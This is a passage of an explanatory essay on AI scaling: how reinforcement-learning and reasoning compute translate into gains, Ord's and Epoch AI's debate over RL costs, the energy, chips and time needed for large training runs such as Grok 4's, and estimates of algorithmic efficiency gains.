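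Meta tries to limit that growth by penalising long thinking during training, while still rewarding correct answers. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Developers therefore have some control over the length of attempts and can shorten some of them to lower costs.

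### Better pretraining makes RL pay more

A curve fitted to one model can't show how RL would have gone from a better starting point. Varying both stages of training takes too much compute at full scale, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used small chess models instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games. They then trained the models on worked examples and used RL to train them on puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was right.

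Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. This is the log-linear curve again, but now pretraining determines both its height and its slope. Models with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and larger models gained slightly more as well.

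A language model with 1 billion parameters behaved similarly on mathematics. Its training team saved copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and the later copies scored higher and improved faster under RL. Shen and colleagues describe this as a local trend that holds only while the test is neither too easy nor too hard. They chose the log-linear formula because most of their runs were too short to show where performance levels off. For the one model size where they could estimate that ceiling, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling.

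The slope of an RL curve therefore depends partly on pretraining. A developer who improves pretraining can get more from the next tenfold increase in RL compute than from the last, though the total compute behind that gain includes the extra pretraining. Neither kind of compute easily substitutes for the other. In the chess experiments, RL on a weak starting model wasted much of its compute. The best share of compute to give to RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Nobody knows whether this share keeps rising at the scale of commercial models, which use at least 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

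Pretraining may also determine how much RL can improve a model. For the larger chess models, RL made the first answer more reliable but barely changed the share of puzzles they solved at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining raised that share. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had been very unlikely, and sometimes that of a wrong move.

Language models show the same mixture. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and often found that RL had reduced the number of problems they could solve, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved from 34% to 51%. So RL can extend what a model can do, but much of its benefit comes from making the model reliably solve problems it previously solved only sometimes. That part of the benefit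 must run out once the model always solves them.

### A log-linear law for two games

Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so they will flatten even if the underlying skill keeps growing. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) by using Elo ratings, which have no upper limit. They trained small neural networks from scratch to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game in which the player explores a series of levels and fights enemies.

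Elo ratings come from chess. They turn results between players into a scale on which a lead of D points gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two agents with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead raises an agent's chance to 91%. Both games are single-player, so Zheng and colleagues created matches by having every trained agent play the same 1,024 versions of a game. The agent with the higher score in each version won.

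For each tenfold increase in compute, the best achievable Elo rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it about 80% of the time in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, it would win about 94% and 93% of the time, respectively. Because the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds of winning follow a power law, growing about fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute.

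Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the prediction was 41 points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At 10^19, it was about 80 points too high for both games. The predictions were still useful, since an 80-point advantage raises the chance of winning an even contest only to 61%, but the shortfall may mean that gains from compute are starting to shrink. For agents whose size the researchers chose in advance from their fitted laws, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax. Those sizes may also no longer have been the best, which the researchers could not rule out because they tested only one at the largest scale.

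The largest Craftax run still set a record, scoring 54.0% compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. It used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were trying to use compute efficiently rather than save data. That approach suits a game that a computer can run quickly, but it would be a poor choice for tasks where each attempt takes hours or costs money.

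In Craftax, the larger of two models performed better at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the game's rules. Agents first learn to fight, which is easy and earns points. They then learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more and doesn't require fighting on the first level, and as they do, they stop fighting. Swapping one skill for another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from playing more frames with the same compute. The researchers argue from this that no single scaling law will hold for every RL environment.

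The straight line also depended on the unit used to measure performance. With average game score instead of Elo, the Craftax results did not fit a line, and the predictions at 10^18 FLOP were far off. Elo has a drawback too, because it predicts who would win but does not measure how well anyone plays.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues in which lengthening the tasks in game experiments changed the constant factor in the scaling law but not the exponent. If language models behave similarly, a task twice as long would need more compute to reach the same performance, but the scaling curve would keep the same shape. A developer who keeps moving to longer tasks would still need more compute each time, in addition to the compute needed to improve performance at each length.

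### Ord's comparison with reasoning compute

Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI drew attention to this in September 2024, when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of the model's AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against reasoning compute.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compared how scores rise with reasoning compute and with RL compute. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the reasoning compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute.

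The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. At the rate in the o1 chart, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the RL compute. A later chart, covering the training of both o1 and o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, the rise from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times the compute. These differences don't affect the general point.

Ord also checked the rule against finished models. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens per answer, after about ten times as much RL. That fits the rule, under which ten times the RL should improve performance as much as about three times the reasoning compute. On software and science tests, GPT-5 also matched o3 with a third of the tokens. This is weaker evidence because it supports the rule only if GPT-5 also had ten times as much RL, which Ord infers from the pattern itself.

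The comparison matters because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for reasoning each time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training. Most of their improvement came from writing about 30 times as many tokens, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

Scaling up RL added little compute at first because RL started so small. R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The table extends Ord's arithmetic. Its last column gives the amount of lifetime use at which a tenfold increase in RL would take as much compute as tripling the tokens per answer, assuming both bring the same gain.

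| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute rises by | Use at which both options cost the same |
|---|---:|---:|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× | 0.045 times pretraining |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 0.45 times pretraining |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | 4.5 times pretraining |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× | 45 times pretraining |

Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than they did on training them. For such a developer, RL is clearly the better choice for the first two steps. It is also the better choice for the third if people use the model enough, so developers have no particular reason to stop when RL compute equals pretraining compute. But the steps soon become very expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that RL compute for its Grok 4 had reached the level of pretraining compute by July 2025.

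In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The version published a month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated that RL could scale up about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and another tenfold after that. Ord expected only slight slowing in 2026 and more from 2027.

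The essay's most dramatic estimate is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. For Grok 4, that would take a million data centres as large as the 200,000-chip one that trained it. Each GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last, and two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that this produces about the same gain as 1,000 times the reasoning compute. The estimate then doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a million. Any error in the slopes grows at each step, and the unrounded slopes from the o1 charts give about 285,000 instead. That much compute would also be unaffordable, but the result is too sensitive to the slopes to show much about frontier models.

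### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that data on RL are limited and that the cost of reasoning is temporary. But it accepted much of Ord's case, including that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, this often takes less additional compute than more RL. It also agreed that RL helps with new tasks largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of using it.

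Ord's November version reproduces a labelled chart and confirms that both axes span a factor of 100, which already answered the objection that the o1 charts had no numbers on the compute axis. The rest of the objection is still valid, because the RL slope comes from a few data points on one mathematics competition, all from one company, and outsiders don't know the details of the training.

Epoch AI also pointed to experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as an older method's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the total cost, so its early slopes may be unusually shallow. This is a good argument, and Shen and colleagues later strengthened it by showing that better pretraining also made the curves steeper. Longer attempts could explain part of the difference too. If the length of o1's attempts grew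 in proportion to the number of updates, as R1-Zero's did, that alone would halve the slope against compute, and controlling the length would restore some of it. We should therefore treat 10,000 as a description of OpenAI's RL in 2024 and 2025, not of RL in general.

The comparison can give an exchange rate only for gains that either kind of compute could achieve. Epoch AI notes that RL makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of reasoning, including many of the long software tasks in METR's tests.

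Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Costs fall because smaller models imitate the reasoning of larger ones, reasoning becomes more concise and computing gets cheaper.

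*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This support is only partly independent, because some of the data come from Epoch AI. The paper also supports Ord's argument, as it finds that much recent progress on benchmarks has been possible only with more costly models. Epoch AI cautions that small models that imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest, and that the fall in prices may slow.

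How long a new level of capability stays expensive depends on how much more reasoning it needs and how fast prices fall. If it needs 100 times the reasoning compute of the last level, its cost will fall to what the last level cost in two years if prices drop 10-fold a year, or in just under three if they drop 5-fold. At those rates, the 30-fold increase that came with the first reasoning models takes about one and a half to two years to offset. Users who always want the best model will keep paying the high price if developers introduce another such increase before then. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines whether costs are rising this way for the agents that METR tests. Epoch AI objects that the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, which leaves out later price drops. That objection is fair for the cost of old capabilities,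 but the best models at release are the right ones for measuring the cost of new capabilities.

Part of the rising cost comes from AI taking on larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that we should expect the compute per task to rise roughly in line with the length of the task, as a person's wages do. The cost that matters to a customer is the cost per hour of human work replaced, and that doesn't rise when an agent uses ten times the compute to finish ten times the work. Epoch AI likewise suggests comparing even a high initial price with what people would charge.

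Reasoning compute may also have limits. Ord's 100-fold rule describes a common pattern, but on some tests scores rise more slowly or level off below 80%. In a later comment, Ord points out that the published curves stop before reaching the amount of text that current models can hold at once, which is about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that limit, a model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work, and Ord guesses that the gains will be smaller.

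Ord is probably right that RL compute can't keep growing as fast as it did. If GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold twice in the 11 months between o1 and GPT-5. Once RL makes up most of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which Epoch AI estimates has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, roughly three times as long as before. Gains from additional RL compute should therefore come about a third as fast, unless methods or pretraining improve.

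Capability scores haven't shown such a slowdown so far. In Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, the best ECI score is still rising at the faster pace that began with reasoning models. This is only a weak test of Ord's forecast, because Ord expects the main slowdown to start in 2027 and because the loss of OpenAI's base models fell sharply in 2026. Ord also warns that benchmarks now overstate AI progress, since developers concentrate RL on skills they can check automatically and care about most.

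## How compute turns into energy and training time

Scaling laws express cost in FLOP, but a developer pays for chips, electricity and months of waiting. Three formulas convert one into the other:

chip-seconds = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation)

energy = chip-seconds × watts per chip × overhead

duration = chip-seconds / number of chips

A chip-second is one chip running for one second. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* puts it at 30% to 75% at best, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Overhead covers everything else on the site that draws power, such as network switches and cooling.

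### A large run worked through

The training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 57% of the H100's peak speed of about 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic. That utilisation is high for a run that was perhaps half reinforcement learning, in which chips are often idle. Either some of the arithmetic used a faster 8-bit format or one of the estimates is wrong.

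An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and Epoch AI assumes that it averages three quarters of that during training. Other computing equipment multiplies the power by 2.03, and cooling and power conversion multiply it by another 1.2. Each chip therefore accounts for about 1.28 kilowatts, and 246 million chip-hours use about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

With 200,000 chips, the number xAI had at the site, the run would last 51 days and draw about 255 megawatts (MW). With half as many chips, it would draw half the power but last 102 days, so it would use the same amount of energy.

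An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), so 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes for a year. Ostrovsky compares it to a town of 4,000 people, which sounds much smaller because that comparison counts all the energy Americans use, including fuel for transport and industry.

Electricity was a small part of the training cost. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, 310 GWh costs $25 million to $62 million, out of an estimated $490 million for the whole run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found a smaller share, 2% to 6%, for earlier models, partly because it also counted staff costs.

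These figures are rough because xAI's public statements about the run are vague. They also leave out the experiments and abandoned models that came before the run. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three AI companies. If the same was true at xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh.

Newer chips would use less energy for the same training run. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and draws up to 1,000 watts, so it does about 1.6 times as many operations per joule (one watt for one second) as the H100. At the same utilisation and overhead, the Grok 4 run would take 108 million chip-hours on B200s and use a little under 200 GWh.

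### Compute has grown faster than efficiency

Epoch AI estimated the power drawn by 45 leading training runs between 2010 and 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has tracked the efficiency of AI chips in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The table lists their estimates alongside several others.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Compute of leading language-model runs, since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
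| Power drawn by leading training runs, since 2010 | 2.1× | Epoch AI |
| Length of leading training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | Epoch AI |
| Operations per joule of leading AI chips, past decade | 1.3–1.4× | Spencer and Singh |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI site, since 2024 | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest AI site, since 2024 | 2.3× | Epoch AI |

Compute has grown faster than operations per joule. GPT-3 (2020) drew about 4.8 MW during training, and Grok 3 (2025) drew about 110 MW. Between the two models, compute rose about 1,100-fold and power rose about 23-fold.

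Epoch AI attributes compute growing faster than power to three changes over ten years. Better hardware brought a 12-fold gain, arithmetic with fewer bits per number an 8-fold gain, and longer runs a 4-fold gain. Longer runs reduce power but not energy, because a run that takes four times as long at a quarter of the power uses the same energy. The other two changes together raised operations per joule 96-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI puts compute growth over the longer period at about 4-fold a year, so the energy for a leading run must have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the trends in power and run length gives a similar figure, about 2.9-fold.

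The training-run data end in 2025, but data for single sites run into 2026 and show the same pattern. Computing capacity at the largest site doubles every seven months and power capacity doubles every ten months, which implies that computing capacity per watt rises about 43% a year.

Some sources of these savings will run out. Developers can halve an 8-bit number format only three more times before reaching a single bit, and accuracy would probably suffer well before that. According to Spencer and Singh, cooling and power conversion add only 10 to 20 percent to electricity use at the best large sites, which leaves little more to save. They also report that chip efficiency gains are gradually slowing, but they see more room for improvement in moving data, which uses a growing share of the energy.

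Better chips slow the rise in energy per capability gain but don't come close to stopping it. Halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes roughly 30 to 90 times the compute. If operations per joule rise 1.4-fold a year and nothing else improves, a developer with a fixed amount of energy for each training run has to wait 10 to 13 years for each halving. A developer who wants 50 times the compute after only three years needs about 18 times the energy.

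Better algorithms make a large difference to this calculation. If they cut the compute needed threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, a fixed energy budget would allow a halving about every 2.7 years. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen even faster, by at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

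### Lu's case for repeated doublings

Chien-Ping Lu builds a general argument on the gap between compute and energy in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. Lu separates logical compute, the arithmetic that a standard version of the model would need, from the physical resources that deliver it. With average power P, time T and efficiency E, measured in logical FLOP per joule,

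P × T = logical compute / E

Efficiency in this sense depends on the chips, the number format, the model's architecture and the software that coordinates the system. If a new design reaches the same loss with half the arithmetic, Lu would say that logical compute has stayed the same and efficiency has doubled. Such gains reduce the resources needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor, without changing the scaling law's exponent.

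Lu then asks how fast the loss falls if the energy budget is the same every year and efficiency doubles β times a year. Compute accumulates over the years, and after t years the share of the reducible loss that remains is

(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the exponent that relates loss to compute. Lu's chart uses κ = 0.063. The Chinchilla constants published in 2022 give 0.154, so the table shows both.

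| Efficiency growth per year | Doublings per year (β) | Compute after ten years | Loss remaining, κ = 0.063 | Loss remaining, κ = 0.154 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 11× | 86% | 69% |
| 1.4× | 0.5 | 90× | 75% | 50% |
| 1.7× | 0.75 | 350× | 69% | 41% |
| 4× | 2 | 760,000× | 43% | 12% |

The second row is close to the recent pace of AI chips. With the Chinchilla exponent, that pace halves the reducible loss once in a decade. The third row is the pace at which algorithms for a fixed image-recognition task improved from 2012 to 2019, a doubling every 16 months. Lu also converts a 280-fold fall in the price of using a GPT-3.5-level model over two years into about four doublings a year, but cautions that this figure isn't comparable because it measures the cost of using models.

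The formula overstates progress because it adds up the compute of all ten years, as if a developer spent the decade on a single run. A developer who starts a new run each year has only that year's compute. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, that compute is 32 times the original after ten years, and 59% of the original loss remains. Without efficiency growth, a new run each year would bring no progress. This correction strengthens Lu's conclusion that progress on a fixed energy budget requires repeated doublings of efficiency.

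Energy budgets have grown, however, as developers have roughly doubled the power drawn by their leading training runs every year. Lu grants that larger clusters can provide some of the progress, so doublings in efficiency become strictly necessary only when power stops growing.

### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a machine more intelligent than people, if it ran on present semiconductors, would need far more power than any country can generate. Their equation is

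power = power of one brain × f × G × s

where f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people the machine must match, and s is how far it must surpass them.

They estimate f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate mouse brain tissue in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts (GW), whereas a real brain runs on about 12 watts. The simulation also needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity, so they multiply by another 30,000 and get f = 2.7 × 10^13. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

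Matching one person (G = 1) would then take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Matching all 8 billion people together would take 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output.

The paper divides 2.7 GW by 12 watts and gets 900 million, but the correct result is 225 million, so every later figure is four times too high. After the correction, a single-person machine would still need 200 times American capacity.

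The assumptions matter far more. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out an equally complex computation. Their only evidence for this is the complexity of neurons. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes vastly more energy than adding two numbers, so we can't infer the energy needed for the addition from the energy used by the simulation. They say a less literal imitation might save a factor of 1,000, but that this would reduce the problem without solving it. Yet by their own figures, that saving would bring the power needed for the single-person machine slightly below American generating capacity.

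We can also compare brains and computers on work that both do. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 12-watt brain uses that much in three minutes, and many people would take longer to write the answer. A task that used 1,000 times as much energy would use what a brain does in 50 hours. These comparisons put f at roughly 1 to 1,000 for such work, depending on how long a person would take, which is far below 10^13.

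Stiefel and Coggan would reply that producing text is a limited skill and doesn't amount to human intelligence. Current models still fall short of people in important ways. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including the two strongest on its capability index, met the standard it sets for employees on its own work tasks. But for the estimate to hold, the abilities that models lack would have to require billions of times more energy than the ones they have.

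The brain's advantage is larger in learning. A brain running at 12 watts for twenty years uses about 2.1 megawatt-hours, roughly 1/150,000 of the energy used to train Grok 4. But a developer can copy a trained model any number of times and spread the training energy over all its users.

*A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* called energy a "hard limit" as a preprint, but the published version calls it a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" and says superintelligence is possible in principle with other technology.

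### The physical minimum

Physics does set a lower limit on the energy of ordinary computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

At its peak speed, an H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation. The minimum possible energy depends on how many bits the operation erases. If it erased only 16, the H100 would be using about 15 million times the minimum. If it erased 1,000, which is more realistic for ordinary circuits with many intermediate steps, the ratio would be about 250,000. If energy efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, closing those gaps would take about 49 and 37 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less than this minimum,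 but Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it could run fast enough.

Practical limits will come much sooner. As transistors shrink, the energy needed to switch them approaches the energy of random thermal motion, so they begin to switch by accident. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this would limit transistor gates to about 4 or 5 nanometres, a size the industry would reach by about 2030. The wavelength of the light used to etch chips sets another limit at around the same time. New materials, stacked layers of transistors and more specialised chips could allow further improvement, but its pace isn't guaranteed.

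Forecasts based on such limits have a poor record. In 2023, Constantin also described a scenario in which slow memory limited training compute growth to a factor of three by 2030. Grok 4, released little more than two years after GPT-4, used about 24 times as much compute.

### What developers run out of first

Electricity is cheap compared with the equipment that uses it. Spencer and Singh put the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant. Supplying one kilowatt for a year costs $700 to $1,750 at the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes. Developers who can afford the chips can therefore usually afford the power, but have more trouble getting it delivered.

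In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines about five. Epoch AI (2025) is less worried about power than many others are, because it found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW site running in 122 days. Data centres could also draw on 76 GW of spare capacity in the American grid if they partly shut down at peak times, which would cut their annual use by only 0.25%. But gas turbines may not work for the whole industry, because everyone orders them from the same few manufacturers. According to the IEA, turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

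Chips are probably the tighter limit for now. One company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). These chips also need a lot of high-bandwidth memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Spencer and Singh report that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to build, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

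Developers could get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. In Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, a developer with a fixed release date must choose when to start. Starting earlier gives more training time, while starting later gives better chips and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves effective compute proportional to

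T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the compute a dollar buys 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.40 and the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, it would be only 5.7 months. The limit is less strict for a developer who can add new chips or change methods during a run.

At the recent rate of growth, the longest runs would reach this length around May 2027, with Epoch AI's 90% interval spanning August 2025 to September 2029. For compute to keep growing fivefold a year after that, the computing capacity used for each run would also have to grow fivefold a year, instead of about 3.6-fold.

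Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so developers might have to spread a run over several sites. This forecast fits poorly with the IEA's, in which Spencer and Singh project that AI-focused data centres will together use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 53 GW. A 10 GW run would take almost a fifth of that while it lasted. By the same measure, Grok 4 would have taken about 1.5% in 2025. Either the IEA's projection is too low, or training will take capacity away from paying customers, or the yearly doubling of training power will end before 2030.

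Companies may be unable to afford continued growth in training compute. Data centres with 10 GW of capacity would cost $400 billion to $500 billion at present prices. If the equipment lasted five years, a nine-month run would use up $60 billion to $75 billion of that, compared with $490 million for the whole Grok 4 run. The largest technology companies are already putting almost all their operating cash flow into capital investment and borrowing more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Four more years at that pace would take it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US economic output.

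## How fast better methods reduce the compute needed

If money, chips and power can't keep growing at their recent pace, more of AI's progress will have to come from methods that need less compute. Researchers measure these savings by comparing the compute that an old and a new method need to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 900 units of compute to reach some score and the new one takes 300, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

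### What published models reveal

Rerunning old methods at full scale would cost too much, so most estimates come from lists of published models with their dates, performance and estimated compute. One approach is to pick a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. Few models perform at any one level, so an estimate can depend on a single pair of models and be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed falls 240-million-fold a year.

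The other approach fits an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this with 231 language models and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, which most people round to three. At threefold a year, a result that now takes ten times today's compute will take today's amount in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3).

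The interval has since become much wider. Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, gives it as 1.5- to 64-fold a year with updated data in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), so a tenfold saving could take anywhere from under 7 months to almost 6 years. The equation also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. If small models were published mainly when they were unusually good for their size, the data would make compute look less useful than it is, and the equation would attribute too much improvement to the passage of time. Ho cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill in which the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

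Later estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute needed to reach each score on a capability index. Patel and Han trained small models with methods and text from different years. Ho's best guess covers all stages of training, including RL.

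| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to offset a tenfold requirement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Epoch AI, pretraining | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho, all training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 7 months |

Ho gives an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold and says the guess might change from day to day. Part of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later model that used about the same training compute but scores far higher on MMLU. That comparison implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

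The 60-fold figure applies to matching a level that some model has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A latecomer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher. The 60-fold rate therefore probably overstates how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for the next gain.

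### Better text and better models

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look very different, and suspects that better training data account for much of the gain.

Patel and Han compared how much newer model recipes and newer training text each reduce the compute needed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text, then trained models on combinations from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the text from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered scrape of the web. At the largest budget, the newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, while the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

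Multiplied together, those two savings would cut the compute needed 44-fold, but the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The savings evidently overlap, although a simple sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

These experiments probably understate the total. They left out synthetic data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, and the models were too small to benefit from some newer designs. But Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If so, the saving from better data would shrink as compute grows.

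Many improvements make large amounts of compute usable, so they don't appear as savings. Training a very large model can fail when the updates to its parameters become unstable or the hardware runs out of memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long passages of text. The original transformer could in principle process them, but it needed so much memory that the chips would have done almost no useful arithmetic. Later designs needed less memory, at first with some loss of quality and then with much less.

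### Ord's claim about the constant factor

Better algorithms can offset rising compute requirements for years without changing how those requirements grow with quality. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimates that compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed threefold, which together raised effective compute 12-fold a year. But Ord argues that if higher quality took exponentially more compute before a year of better algorithms, it still does afterward, with a constant factor three times smaller. Computer scientists wouldn't consider that reduction a solution to exponential growth.

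The threefold estimate can't establish that better methods bring the same saving at every model size, because that is largely built into the equation behind it. The equation applies one saving per year to models of every size. If a new method saved little on small models and a lot on large ones, the fit would blend those savings into a single rate.

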